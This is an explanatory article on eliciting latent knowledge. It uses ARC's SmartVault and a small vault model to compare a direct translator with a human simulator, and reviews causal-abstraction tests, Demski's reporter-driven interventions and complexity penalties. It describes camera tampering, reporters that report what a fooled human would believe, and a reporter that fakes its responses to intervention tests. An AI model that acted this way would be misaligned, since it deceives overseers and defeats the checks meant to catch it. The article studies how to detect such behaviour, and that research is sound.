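# Translating a human's variables or simulating the human's inference: how to tell two maps from an AI's world model apart

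## Two ways to fill in a human's variables

Eliciting latent knowledge is the AI safety problem of getting an AI system to report what its internal model of the world represents, including facts that no person can check. A system that learned to predict camera footage may represent a great deal that never appears on camera. People will want to ask it questions in their own terms, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, but the system's internal quantities may not correspond neatly to "diamond" or "vault". Answering such questions therefore requires a map from those quantities to human concepts.

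The map could be a translation, which finds the part of the AI's model that represents the diamond's position and sets the answer from there. It could also be an imitation of human judgement, which takes the footage the AI expects, works out what a person would conclude from it, and returns that conclusion. The two give the same answer when the person would judge correctly, but they can differ when the footage is misleading. Researchers have proposed several conditions for telling translation from imitation but have not settled on one. Stating the difference exactly requires a little probability theory and causal theory.

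### World models, latent variables and interventions

A world model is a system's internal account of which states the world can be in, how they change and what can be observed in each. A person who sees a wet street and concludes that it rained overnight is using one. The wet street is an observation. The rain is a latent variable, a quantity in the model that the person infers without observing directly.

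A Bayes net, or Bayesian network, is a common way of writing such a model down. It has variables, arrows that run from each variable to those that depend on it, and a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point at it. The arrows never form a loop. Once the values of a variable's parents are known, only variables downstream of it can change its probability further. This keeps the net compact, because the probability of a complete state of the world is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Inference works backward from an observation, such as the wet street, to the probability of each value of the latent variables.

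A structural causal model uses equations in place of probability tables, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. A gas grill, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), needs three of them:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

With the gas connected, the knob at 3 (high), the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

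An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, cuts it off from its usual causes, and recomputes only the variables that depend on it. Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame is low whatever the gas level. This intervention, which researchers write as do(flame = 1), replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1". Solving the equations again gives rare meat, while the gas level stays at 3. A cook who merely observes a low flame can infer that the gas is low, but setting the flame by hand gives the cook no such information.

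### The SmartVault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report published in December of that year by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. It describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is a predictor, which takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate predicted footage as good or bad, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted footage should rate well.

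Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some stop the thief. Others let the diamond be stolen but put a picture of it in front of the camera or leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, so the footage looks just as good. This is tampering, which means changing what the sensors show without changing the thing they are meant to show, and nothing in a search for good-looking footage rules it out. More cameras would help to a degree, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat any number of sensors and because owners would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

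But the predictor already has the missing information in some form. Suppose a thief puts up a screen so that the camera goes on showing a diamond during the theft. If the predictor correctly predicts what the camera will show, its computation must reflect the screen somewhere. ARC proposes training a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on scenes simple enough that they are confident of the answers, and hope that it also answers well in scenes they cannot judge.

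Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter learns. To make this concrete, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, and that the nets differ. They accept that no real system is this tidy, but they argue that a predictor could be a Bayes net, so a training method that fails on one has failed in a possible case. They also see no reason to think that a messier predictor would make honest reporting easier.

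Under that assumption, the predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video in its own net and infers probabilities for everything else. For each variable in the human's net, the desired reporter then applies a function to the relevant parts of the predictor's net to find the variable's value. Say the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The function searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the human's options covers that spot. Once the human's variables are filled in, the reporter answers the question from whichever of them the human would have used. This is the direct translator, an abstraction map that sets each human variable from the part of the AI's model that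 represents the same thing. An abstraction map is a function that assigns values to a human's variables for each state of an AI's finer world model.

The reporter that ARC fears, the human simulator, takes much less from the predictor. It reads off only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part. It then fills in every other variable by running the human's own inference on that material, and answers from the result. In ARC's wording, the direct translator fills in "what the human should believe", while the human simulator fills in "what the human would believe" after seeing the video and the actions. The two give identical answers on scenes that the human judges correctly, so the training score cannot distinguish them there. Where a training answer is wrong, the score favours the simulator because it reproduces the mistake.

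Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that two parts of this account are imprecise. They have no formal definition of what it means for the predictor to "know" that the diamond is gone. They rely instead on informal signs, chiefly that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks whether the diamond is present, and that the predictions are good because it does. They also restrict themselves to clear cases, such as a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake. They leave aside cases that are harder to classify, such as someone replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

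The other, more important gap is that they have no precise account of the functions the direct translator applies, or of why such functions should exist at all. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so translating means going from the predictor's net to reality and then from reality to the human's net. Nobody can go through reality directly, because people and machines have access to it only through some model.

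### The example with three variables on each side

A much smaller vault is enough to show the two maps at work. The AI's model has three quantities:

- x, the position of the diamond
- k, which is 1 if a screen with a picture of the diamond stands before the camera, and 0 if not
- c, the image, which is 1 if it shows a diamond and 0 if it does not

The image shows a diamond if x lies inside the vault, k = 1, or both. The human's model also has three variables: D (the diamond is present), T (someone has tampered with the camera) and C (the camera shows a diamond). In this model, C = 1 exactly when D = 1 or T = 1. Before looking at the image, the human assigns P(D = 1) = 0.5 and P(T = 1) = 0.01, and treats D and T as independent.

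Now the camera shows a diamond. The human's model allows an empty image only if the diamond is gone and nobody has tampered, which has probability 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. So P(C = 1) = 0.505, and

P(D = 1 | C = 1) = 0.5 / 0.505 ≈ 0.99.

The human is nearly certain that the diamond is there. The probability of tampering has roughly doubled, to 0.01 / 0.505 ≈ 0.02, because tampering could also explain the image, but it is still small. D and T are also no longer independent, as happens whenever two separate causes share an effect and the effect becomes known. If the human now learned from another source that the diamond was gone, tampering would become certain, because nothing else in the model could explain the image.

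In the same model, intervening differs from observing. If an engineer feeds a picture of the diamond straight into the cable, the intervention is do(C = 1), and the probability that the diamond is present stays at 0.5. If someone takes the diamond away, the intervention is do(D = 0), and the probability that the camera still shows a diamond falls to 0.01, the probability of tampering.

The direct translator for this vault sets D = 1 if x lies inside the vault and D = 0 otherwise, and sets T = k and C = c. The human simulator also sets C = c, but it ignores x and k and works out D and T from the human's probabilities. If it reports the most probable combination, it returns D = 1 and T = 0 for every image with a diamond, which has probability 0.495 / 0.505 ≈ 0.98. For an image without one, it returns D = 0 and T = 0, which has probability 1.

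| State of the AI's model | Image | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault, no screen | diamond | D = 1, T = 0 | D = 1, T = 0 |
| Diamond gone, no screen | no diamond | D = 0, T = 0 | D = 0, T = 0 |
| Diamond in the vault, screen up | diamond | D = 1, T = 1 | D = 1, T = 0 |
| Diamond gone, screen up | diamond | D = 0, T = 1 | D = 1, T = 0 |

Without a screen, the maps agree on everything. With a screen up and the diamond in place, they still agree about the diamond, though the simulator fails to report the tampering. They disagree about the diamond, which is what the owner cares about, only in the bottom row, where a screen is up and the diamond is gone. By the human's own probabilities, that row comes up one day in 200. An inspector who checked both maps' answers about the diamond against the vault on 100 ordinary days would have about a 60 per cent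 chance of never finding a difference between the maps.

A rare case may not stay rare once an AI is choosing the actions. The screen guarantees that the image shows a diamond, whereas guarding the diamond does so only if the guarding works. If the search picks actions by the human simulator's answers, the outcome in the bottom row scores as well as the one in the top row and may be easier to bring about.

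Checking the answers against the footage does not help either. In the bottom row, the simulator's answers (diamond present, no tampering) and the translator's (diamond gone, tampering) both imply that the camera shows a diamond, which it does.

### From policies to maps

The distinction is slightly older than its present names. Earlier in 2021, Paul Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considered an AI that learns to do a task, such as making money, while also learning to answer questions about the world. Its question-answering is trained only on questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it predicts a merger, its owner would like it to mention the merger when asked. Christiano called honest answering the intended policy. The alternative was the instrumental policy, a term from his earlier post "Inaccessible Information",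 which gives whatever answer scores well in training, whether or not it is honest. The simplest version is to predict what a human would say. By Christiano's account, many optimists among machine learning researchers expected good enough models to generalise in the intended way, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project.

One worry in that post was that an AI which already has to predict people for its task could reuse the same machinery to produce their answers. Christiano soon saw that the trouble does not depend on this. An AI can reproduce human conclusions without modelling brains or habits, so long as it has the human's world model and can do inference in it. Christiano's notation from that year makes this exact. A human's world model has four parts:

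- S, the possible histories of the world
- P, a probability for each history
- Ω, the possible observations, such as videos
- O, an observation function that gives the observation each history would produce

Write Answer(q, p) for the answer to question q when the probabilities over histories are p. A human who reasons perfectly from an observation ω then gives

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

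The term P(s | O(s) = ω) is the posterior, the probability of each history s once the observation is in. The AI has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and observation function O′, and shares only the observations Ω with the human. Let τ be the map that carries each AI history s′ to the human history that describes the same events. The intended answer is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, τ(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

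Here the AI does the inference in its own model, and the map comes afterwards. The imitation also amounts to a map from AI histories to human ones, though an indirect one:

τ\*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

In the small vault, an AI history is a pair (x, k) and a human history is a pair (D, T). For a missing diamond behind a screen, τ returns (0, 1), while τ\* returns a probability distribution with about 0.98 on (1, 0) and about 0.01 each on (0, 1) and (1, 1).

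The formula for τ\* depends on the AI's state s′ only through O′(s′), the observation that the state would produce. This property defines a human simulator, and it means that any two states that look the same on camera get the same output. A reporter that gives different answers for two such states must be using something besides the observations. It still might not be a translator, because it might be using the wrong information, or translating some variables and simulating others.

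Even a correct τ loses information, because a direct translator answers only the questions that the human already knows how to ask. If the AI's model represents bacteria and the human's does not, the translation can convey that Alice is sick but not which bacteria live where.

At the end of 2021, ARC's report replaced the talk of policies with the terms "direct translator" and "human simulator". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses them to explain the problem. Some later work drops the translation step. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a limit on training for honesty, assuming that the developers and the AI use the same variables and therefore have no mismatch between their models.

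### Errors about a case and errors in the model

A human simulator is only as accurate as the human it simulates, and humans make two kinds of error that need different treatment. An inference error is a wrong conclusion about a particular case, caused by limited evidence or reasoning. A model error is a false belief in the human's world model, such as a wrong probability or causal law.

ARC's report gives a good example of each in a discussion of how to get better training data. Christiano and colleagues suppose that a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the correct answers. The camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone has exploited them, and concludes that the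 camera is sound. This is an inference error, because the observer would understand the plan at once if the operator explained it.

The operator's answers would expose a reporter that simulates this particular observer, but not one that does the best possible inference in the human's model, because that reporter in effect checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The attack relies on physical principles that nobody understands, so more careful reasoning does not help, because the human's model cannot represent that fact. Even this reporter fails to report the tampering, though they say the direct translator would report it.

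In the small vault, the bottom row of the table is an inference error. The human's probabilities and the law for C may both be correct, but the image was the only evidence, and going to the vault would correct the error. Now suppose that tampering really happens half the time, while the human still believes P(T = 1) = 0.01. When the camera shows a diamond, the correct probability that the diamond is present is then 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67, but the human's figure is 0.99. This is a model error, and it makes the human overconfident whenever a diamond appears on camera, even when the diamond is there.

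The direct translator can't make this mistake, because it sets D from x and never uses the human's probabilities. A mistaken causal law is harder to deal with. If the AI's model also includes the transistor fault, the image can show a diamond when the diamond is gone and no screen is up. Setting D from x, T from k and C from c then gives D = 0, T = 0 and C = 1, a combination that the human's law rules out. To return something the human's model allows, the translator has to count the fault as tampering. This is surely what the owner would want, and it is the answer that ARC expects of the direct translator. But T then corresponds to something broader than the screen, roughly that the image no longer reflects what is in the room, and no one would have got that reading from the rule "T = k".

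The definition of a direct translator therefore depends mostly on what counts as "the part of the AI's model that represents the same thing". For D, that part seems obvious. For T, it depends on how far the human's concept extends beyond the cases the human has thought of. A variable that refers to nothing, like the miasma that people once blamed for disease, has no counterpart in the AI's model to copy.

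## Testing the map by intervening on the AI's model

Causal theory offers one way to define when part of the AI's model represents the same thing as a human variable. A quantity in the AI's model represents the diamond if changing it has the effects that the human would expect from moving the diamond, and no others. A tester can check this by comparing two results. For the first, the tester changes the AI's model, runs it to get the consequences and then applies the map. For the second, the tester applies the map first, makes the matching change in the human's model and runs that model to get the consequences. If the two results always match, the human's model is a causal abstraction of the AI's model, meaning a coarser description that still correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

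### Blanking the camera

Watching the vault is not enough to tell the two maps apart, because both satisfy the human's law for the image (C = D or T) in every state that occurs without intervention.

Suppose the diamond is in the vault with no screen, and a tester overwrites the image in the AI's model with a blank one, do(c = 0). The position x does not change, so the direct translator returns D = 1, T = 0, C = 0. The human's model gives the same result for do(C = 0), because blanking the image does not move the diamond. The human simulator infers D from the blank image alone, so it returns D = 0, wrongly reporting that the diamond is gone.

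Or suppose that the diamond is in the vault behind a screen, and the tester removes it with the intervention do(x = outside). The translator changes D from 1 to 0 and leaves T and C alone, as the human's model predicts. The image does not change, so the simulator's answers do not change either.

The table gives these two cases and two more. Each triple lists D, T and C in that order, and the last column shows what the human's model predicts from the simulator's first answer.

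| Start | Intervention | Translator | Simulator | Human's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in, no screen | blank the image | 1,0,1 → 1,0,0 | 1,0,1 → 0,0,0 | 1,0,0 |
| Diamond in, screen up | remove the diamond | 1,1,1 → 0,1,1 | 1,0,1 → 1,0,1 | 0,0,0 |
| Diamond in, no screen | remove the diamond | 1,0,1 → 0,0,0 | 1,0,1 → 0,0,0 | 0,0,0 |
| Diamond out, no screen | put up the screen | 0,0,0 → 0,1,1 | 0,0,0 → 1,0,1 | 0,1,1 |

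The translator's answers agree with the human's model in every row. The simulator's answers agree only in the third, where the camera happens to show the theft. In the last row, hanging up a picture makes the simulator report that the diamond is back.

The choice of intervention therefore matters a good deal. Suppose the tester starts from ordinary days, on which the human's probabilities are correct. Removing the diamond exposes the simulator only if a screen is already up, which is 1 per cent of the time. Blanking the image exposes it whenever the camera was showing a diamond, which is 50.5 per cent of the time. Putting up a screen exposes it every time, because the simulator never reports tampering.

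The strongest argument for the causal test is that without interventions, only a visit to the vault on a rare day would expose the simulator's mistake about the diamond. Blanking the image exposes the simulator about half the time, and the tester doesn't need to know where the diamond is, only that changing a picture doesn't move the diamond. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the idea behind this test as the theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

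### Which intervention counts as which

The test requires pairing each change in the AI's model with a change in the human's model. The pairings in the table are based on common sense. A general definition has to specify where the pairing comes from, and the main definitions differ on this.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, leave the pairing open. Their exact transformation uses two functions. The function τ maps states of a detailed, low-level model to states of a coarser, high-level one, and ω maps interventions to interventions. Write X for the low-level variables and Y for the high-level ones. For every allowed low-level intervention i, the definition requires that

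distribution of τ(X) under do(i) = distribution of Y under do(ω(i)).

The function ω must map at least one low-level intervention to each allowed high-level intervention. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention includes all the settings of another, its high-level counterpart must include all the settings of the other's counterpart. Rubenstein and colleagues show that without this rule, leaving the low-level model alone could count as setting a variable in the high-level model.

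Their example of a failed abstraction is total blood cholesterol. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease. Two diets can raise the total equally, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and push the risk in opposite directions, so no law about the total alone can predict the effect of both.

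Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that exact transformation is far too easy to satisfy. If two models allow no interventions and each has only one possible history, τ can send every state of one model to the only state that occurs in the other. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, even if one describes the weather and the other a chess game. This happens because the definition constrains the high-level model only in situations that have positive probability under some allowed intervention. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) likewise calls the definition arguably too flexible. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a case in which the high-level model has lost a causal link and still passes, and warns that allowing fewer interventions loosens the connection between the levels.

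Requiring the two routes to agree for every probability distribution prevents that trick but allows another, because whoever proposes the map can still choose ω. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, while the second model has the same two variables with no link between them. The only intervention allowed in the first model is setting X₁, and the only one allowed in the second is setting both variables to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions, each model passes as an abstraction of the other, even though the second lacks the causal link from X₁ to X₂.

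They fix this by deriving ω from τ. They take all the low-level states in which the chosen variables have the values that the intervention gives them, and use τ to map each one to a high-level state. If the result is exactly the set of states in which certain high-level variables have certain values, the intervention counts as setting those variables to those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no high-level counterpart and is left out of the test. Under the direct translator, for example, the states with c = 0 map to all the human-level states with C = 0, so blanking the image counts as do(C = 0).

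Beckers and Halpern then define three relations, each stricter than the one before.

- **τ-abstraction.** The map τ is surjective, which means that it reaches every high-level state, including those that only an intervention could produce. A second surjective map connects the outside factors that drive the two models, and with it both routes give the same state for every allowed intervention. The allowed high-level interventions are the counterparts of the allowed low-level ones.
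- **Strong τ-abstraction.** The tester allows every low-level intervention that has a counterpart, and the counterparts include every possible high-level intervention.
- **Constructive τ-abstraction.** This is a strong τ-abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, and τ sets it from that group alone. No low-level variable belongs to two groups, though some may belong to none.

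The direct translator for the small vault meets all three definitions, with x as the group for D, k for T and c for C.

### How the simulator can pass

If ω can be chosen freely, the human simulator can pass the same test that exposed it. Suppose ω maps blanking the image to setting D = 0, T = 0 and C = 0, and maps inserting a picture of the diamond to setting D = 1, T = 0 and C = 1. All three variables are then fixed, so the human's model returns the values it was given, and the simulator returns the same ones. The case with no intervention also works if the human's probabilities are adjusted so that D = 1 in 50.5 per cent of cases and T = 1 in none. The simulator is therefore an exact transformation as long as the tester changes only the image.

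This would no longer hold if the tester could also remove the diamond. After do(x = outside), the simulator returns D = 1 with probability 0.01, the chance that a screen is up. Nothing in the human's model causes D, so an intervention on that model either fixes D or leaves the probability that D = 1 at 0.505, and no choice of ω can produce 0.01.

For this map, deriving ω from τ widens the loophole instead of closing it. The simulator sends every state with c = 0 to the single human-level state 0,0,0, so under Beckers and Halpern's rule, blanking the image counts as setting all three variables. Removing the diamond leaves two possible outputs, 0,0,0 and 1,0,1. Fixing some variables and leaving the rest free never gives exactly that pair, so the removal has no human-level counterpart and is excluded from the test. Putting up the screen and even doing nothing are excluded too. Only interventions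 that set the image remain, and the simulator passes all of them.

### What blocks it

The simulator still fails the requirement that τ be surjective. Three variables with two values each make eight human-level states. The translator reaches all eight, because a tester can set x, k and c independently. A simulator that returns the likeliest values reaches only two. One that samples from the human's posterior, using unrelated details of the AI's state for randomness, reaches four: 0,0,0 and the three states in which the camera shows a diamond for a reason the human accepts. Neither simulator can reach 1,0,0, where the diamond is in place, there is no tampering and the image is blank. The human's causal law gives that state probability zero, so nobody who reasons by that law will infer it from an image. Strong abstraction is a stricter requirement. A tester can leave each of the three human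 variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which makes 27 interventions, and the likeliest-value simulator has low-level counterparts for only two of them.

The sampling simulator can reach all eight states if the human's model allows for a camera that occasionally glitches, so that no combination of D, T and C is impossible. But the states with c = 0 then map to every human-level state with C = 0, so blanking the image counts as do(C = 0) and nothing more. Under the human's model, D should stay as it was, but the sampled D mostly follows the image, so the simulator fails the original test.

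Constructive abstraction excludes both simulators more directly. It requires each human variable to be computed from its own separate group of low-level variables, and the simulators compute D, T and C from the same variable, the image. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, apart from a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, in which groups of low-level variables do not correspond to single high-level ones. Requiring separate groups therefore adds a condition beyond strong abstraction. Some limit on the form of the map is necessary, since later proofs show that abstraction becomes trivial without one.

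A tester who uses only the one pairing that nobody disputes can avoid these definitions, but will miss some human simulators. The human and the AI share the camera image, so do(c = 0) must count as do(C = 0). This catches the simulator in the table, but not one that computes from x and k the image the camera would have shown and runs the human's inference on that image. If someone blanks the actual image, this second simulator still returns D = 1 and T = 0, with C = 0, as the human's model requires. A missing diamond behind a screen still fools it. To expose it, the tester has to change x or k, and can't say what such a change should count as without already knowing which of the two is the diamond.

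A map can pass every causal test and still be wrong. In the small vault, D and T play the same causal role, since either is enough to put a diamond on camera. A map that sets D from the screen and T from the diamond's position therefore satisfies the definition of constructive abstraction in full, yet it reports that the diamond is safe whenever a screen is up. Ordinary training answers would rule this map out, because it gets D wrong whenever the diamond is in plain view. The interventions are still necessary in this example, because the training answers cannot rule out the simulator.

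The strict definitions can also reject an honest map. ARC's transistor fault, which we can call f, is again an example. A translator that counts the fault as tampering sets T = 1 if k = 1 or f = 1. Suppose the tester takes down the screen, do(k = 0). The fault may or may not be present, so T could still be 0 or 1, and under the derived pairing the intervention counts as doing nothing. But if there was a screen and no fault, T changes from 1 to 0, and the translator fails.

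Beckers and Halpern meet the same difficulty with a falling object, where the low-level variables are velocity, height and mass and the high-level ones are kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so it counts as no intervention on the high-level variables, even though it changes both energies. They avoid this by allowing only interventions that set all three low-level variables together. A tester could likewise require k and f to be set together. That seems reasonable, but the verdict would again depend on which interventions someone chose to allow.

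### Tests that let the models run

Other proposals compare the two models without intervening on either. They usually use commutative diagrams, in which states are connected by arrows and every path between the same two states gives the same result. In Erik Jenner's *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* (2022), most arrows represent the passage of time, and a model is good if its present state is enough to predict its next one. For example, a robot that must catch a ball can track the ball's position and velocity in three dimensions, which predict their own future values well. If it tracks only whether it has caught the ball, it can't predict whether it will. A model that tracks nothing predicts itself perfectly, so Jenner also requires the model to contain enough information to tell whether the robot has succeeded.

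Jenner then looks for a diagram that would pick out the right map from an AI's model to a human's. The obvious candidate describes the human simulator, because it requires that translating the AI's state give whatever the human would believe about the same scene. Another requires the translation that best helps people predict what happens in the world, an idea known as imitative generalisation. A third compares only the two models. It requires that running the AI's model for one step and then translating give the same result as translating first and then running the human's model for one step.

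This last diagram is essentially an entry by Scott Viteri in a contest that ARC held for solutions to the problem. Viteri, in *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, trains a map F from the AI's states to the human's by minimising

Dist(h₁, h₂) + λ|U(h₁) − U(h₂)|.

Here h₁ is the human-level state reached by letting the AI's model predict one step and then applying F, and h₂ is the state reached by applying F first and then letting the human's model predict one step. Dist counts the steps between two states in the human's model, U is the value the human places on a state, and λ sets how much a difference in value matters. Viteri chose this formula to avoid learning a map from co-occurrence alone, which would lose the AI's knowledge of faulty sensors. Viteri hoped that a state with tampering would have different neighbours from a state without it, so that F would map them to different human-level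 states.

In the small vault, the loss is lower for the wrong map. Suppose the diamond is behind a screen, a thief takes it, and the human's model predicts no theft without some sign of one. The direct translator's output changes from 1,1,1 to 0,1,1, but the human's model predicts no change from 1,1,1, so the translator is penalised. The simulator returns 1,0,1 before and after the theft, as the human's model predicts, so it is not penalised. Viteri concedes much the same point, expecting F to learn a "white lie" wherever the human would be fooled in even a single step of prediction. Jenner's diagnosis is that the map can describe a world that is easy to predict in the human's model but has no connection with the real one.

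Symmetry is a problem here too. If both models have only the states "diamond" and "no diamond", swapping the labels carries no penalty. Viteri assumes that realistic models have enough connections between states to prevent exact ties. Readers of a shorter version, *REPL's and ELK*, complained that the proposal takes for granted a way of finding the AI's state and the human's state. In reply, Viteri described an experiment with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The AI would see the majority value in each 3-by-3 square and the human the majority in each 5-by-5 square, and F would succeed if it could suggest beliefs that improved the human's predictions. Success would show that F carries useful information, but it would not rule out a simulator, because in the theft above the simulator's false beliefs predict the camera perfectly.

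Jenner doubts that simple extensions of these diagrams will yield the direct translator and suspects that some important structure is missing. Judging from the vault example, part of what is missing may be interventions. The diagrams cover only changes that happen in the course of events, but the two maps differ most sharply after changes that someone imposes.

*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) gives "simulation" a different, formal meaning based on causal abstraction. On this account, a language model simulates something for a given observer if the observer's causal model of that thing is a causal abstraction of the language model. For a coin, the observer supplies the map from the language model's outputs to heads or tails. In the worked example, the language model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. If it always outputs the likelier word, it fails to simulate a fair coin,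 but if it picks at random with those probabilities, it comes close. A model that writes "H" and "T" instead succeeds only for an observer whose map covers those letters as well as the full words.

Simmons's framework includes interventions, but the coin example omits them for brevity and compares only the resulting probabilities. That comparison cannot distinguish translation from simulation in the vault. If the AI's probabilities match the human's, the direct translator and the sampling simulator both reproduce the human's distribution over D, T and C exactly. If tampering happens half the time but the human still puts it at 0.01, the simulator even scores better. Its answers are about 0.245 from the human's expectations, while the translator's are 0.49, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.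 The framework also assumes that the observer already has a map, whereas the SmartVault's owner needs to know which map to use.

### Intervening through the reporter

All the tests on the small vault assume that the tester can find x, k and c. A trained neural network does not come with labels, and even its order of calculation may differ from the order of the events it models. Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) explains that a computer model of a hurricane may behave like a scale model, with the same causal structure as the storm. The effects of changing the air pressure at one point then spread through the program much as they would through the storm. But a predictor can also reason from later evidence to earlier events, in which case its calculation runs opposite to the direction of cause and effect. Even on a single Bayes net, generating outcomes from causes matches the causal structure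 of what the net describes, while some standard methods of inference do not.

Suppose the tester blanks a frame of the predictor's input video. The predictor's model may then represent the diamond as gone, in which case a direct translator should report D = 0. From outside, this looks like the simulator's mistake. The test requires intervening on the diamond or the image as the predictor models them, and that seems to require the translation the test was supposed to check.

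Demski proposes letting the reporter make the interventions. The reporter would have to answer questions and also modify the predictor so that it reasons as if some answer were different. In a separate step, the reporter would answer further questions without being told which change it had made, and people would compare its answers with their own causal beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong, so Demski suggests averaging the penalty for disagreement over several causal models, weighted by how probable people find each one.

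The proposal won one of the 32 prizes that ARC awarded from 197 entries. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a version that goes as follows:

1. Pick a scene and let a person question the reporter about it.
2. Choose a question Q and a different answer A, and ask what would follow if the answer to Q had been A.
3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter answer A.
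4. Recompute everything downstream of the change in the predictor.
5. Let the reporter answer other questions from the new state, and ask the person whether those answers are plausible.

In the small vault, with the diamond in place behind a screen, we can ask what would follow if the diamond were gone. For the direct translator, the smallest change that gives D = 0 moves x outside and leaves the image the same. The new answers, 0,1,1, make sense. For the human simulator, the only change that gives D = 0 is to blank the image. Its new answers, 0,0,0, also make sense, since a person who believed that nobody had tampered would expect an empty picture after a theft. Asking what would follow if the camera went blank is more revealing, because the simulator then also gives D = 0. If we ask what would follow from tampering, no change to the predictor makes the likeliest-value simulator give T =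 1, so a simple simulator fails, as Demski intended.

ARC offers two counterexamples. One concerns reporters that are not local, meaning that they do not read each answer from a fixed set of variables in the predictor. Step 3 is much easier to carry out properly with a local reporter. But a predictor might store its knowledge as a list of claims in some internal language. Where it stores the diamond's position could then depend on what else it detected and in what order, or on practically random details. The reporter would have to search for the position in each scene, and the smallest edit that changes its answer might not change anything that represents the diamond.

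The other counterexample is a reporter that fakes its interventions. It monitors one fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the human. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of an intervention, such as "the diamond is gone", and works out what a human who saw the original footage would say about that hypothetical case. Altering the signal can take a much smaller edit than producing a realistic theft in the predictor's model, so Step 3 selects this reporter, and its answers after the edit are as consistent as the human's own. Demski had found essentially the same flaw in a reporter that mostly ignores the predictor and uses one section of it to record which intervention people have asked for.

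In the small vault, this reporter does better than the earlier simulators. Suppose the AI's model has an extra variable that affects nothing else, with one code for each of the human's interventions. If the tester changes only this variable, the reporter is an exact transformation in Rubenstein and colleagues' sense, again with adjusted probabilities, and it covers all 27 interventions in the human's model. Overwriting the image directly would still expose the reporter, but in this procedure the tester never chooses where to intervene.

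Demski points out that the cheating reporter suspiciously reads the interventions from the same place whatever the question, whereas an honest one should look in different parts of the predictor for the diamond and for the screen. Constructive abstraction makes this separation a rule by assigning each human variable its own fixed group of the predictor's variables. If ARC is right that a predictor may store the same fact in different places on different occasions, an honest reporter would break the rule too. Letting the reporter choose where to look in each scene would let the honest reporter pass, but a dishonest one could then pass as well by storing information about the diamond in one place and about the screen in another.

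## Preferring the map that costs less

Training answers cannot distinguish the two maps, and a reporter can fake its response to interventions. Another approach is to compare how long a description each map needs and how much computation it takes to run. The AI has already worked out where the diamond is, so looking up the answer should take less computation than reconstructing what a person would infer from the footage. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the hope behind this approach, that a simple route leads from the AI's model to honest answers in ordinary language and that training will find it.

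Training can use such a difference through a regulariser, a penalty that depends on how the reporter works as well as on what it answers. Training then minimises

error on the training answers + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues assume for this purpose that the training answers contain no mistakes. Both maps then have the same error, and training selects whichever has the lower penalty. For each penalty they consider, they look for a case in which the human simulator comes out cheaper.

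### Length of description and running time

A penalty on complexity favours reporters with short descriptions. The simulator has to contain the human's whole model, a method of inference and a way to read off the observations, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the AI's model. The difference in length should be even larger for a reporter that answers just one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, because the translator then needs only a few definitions.

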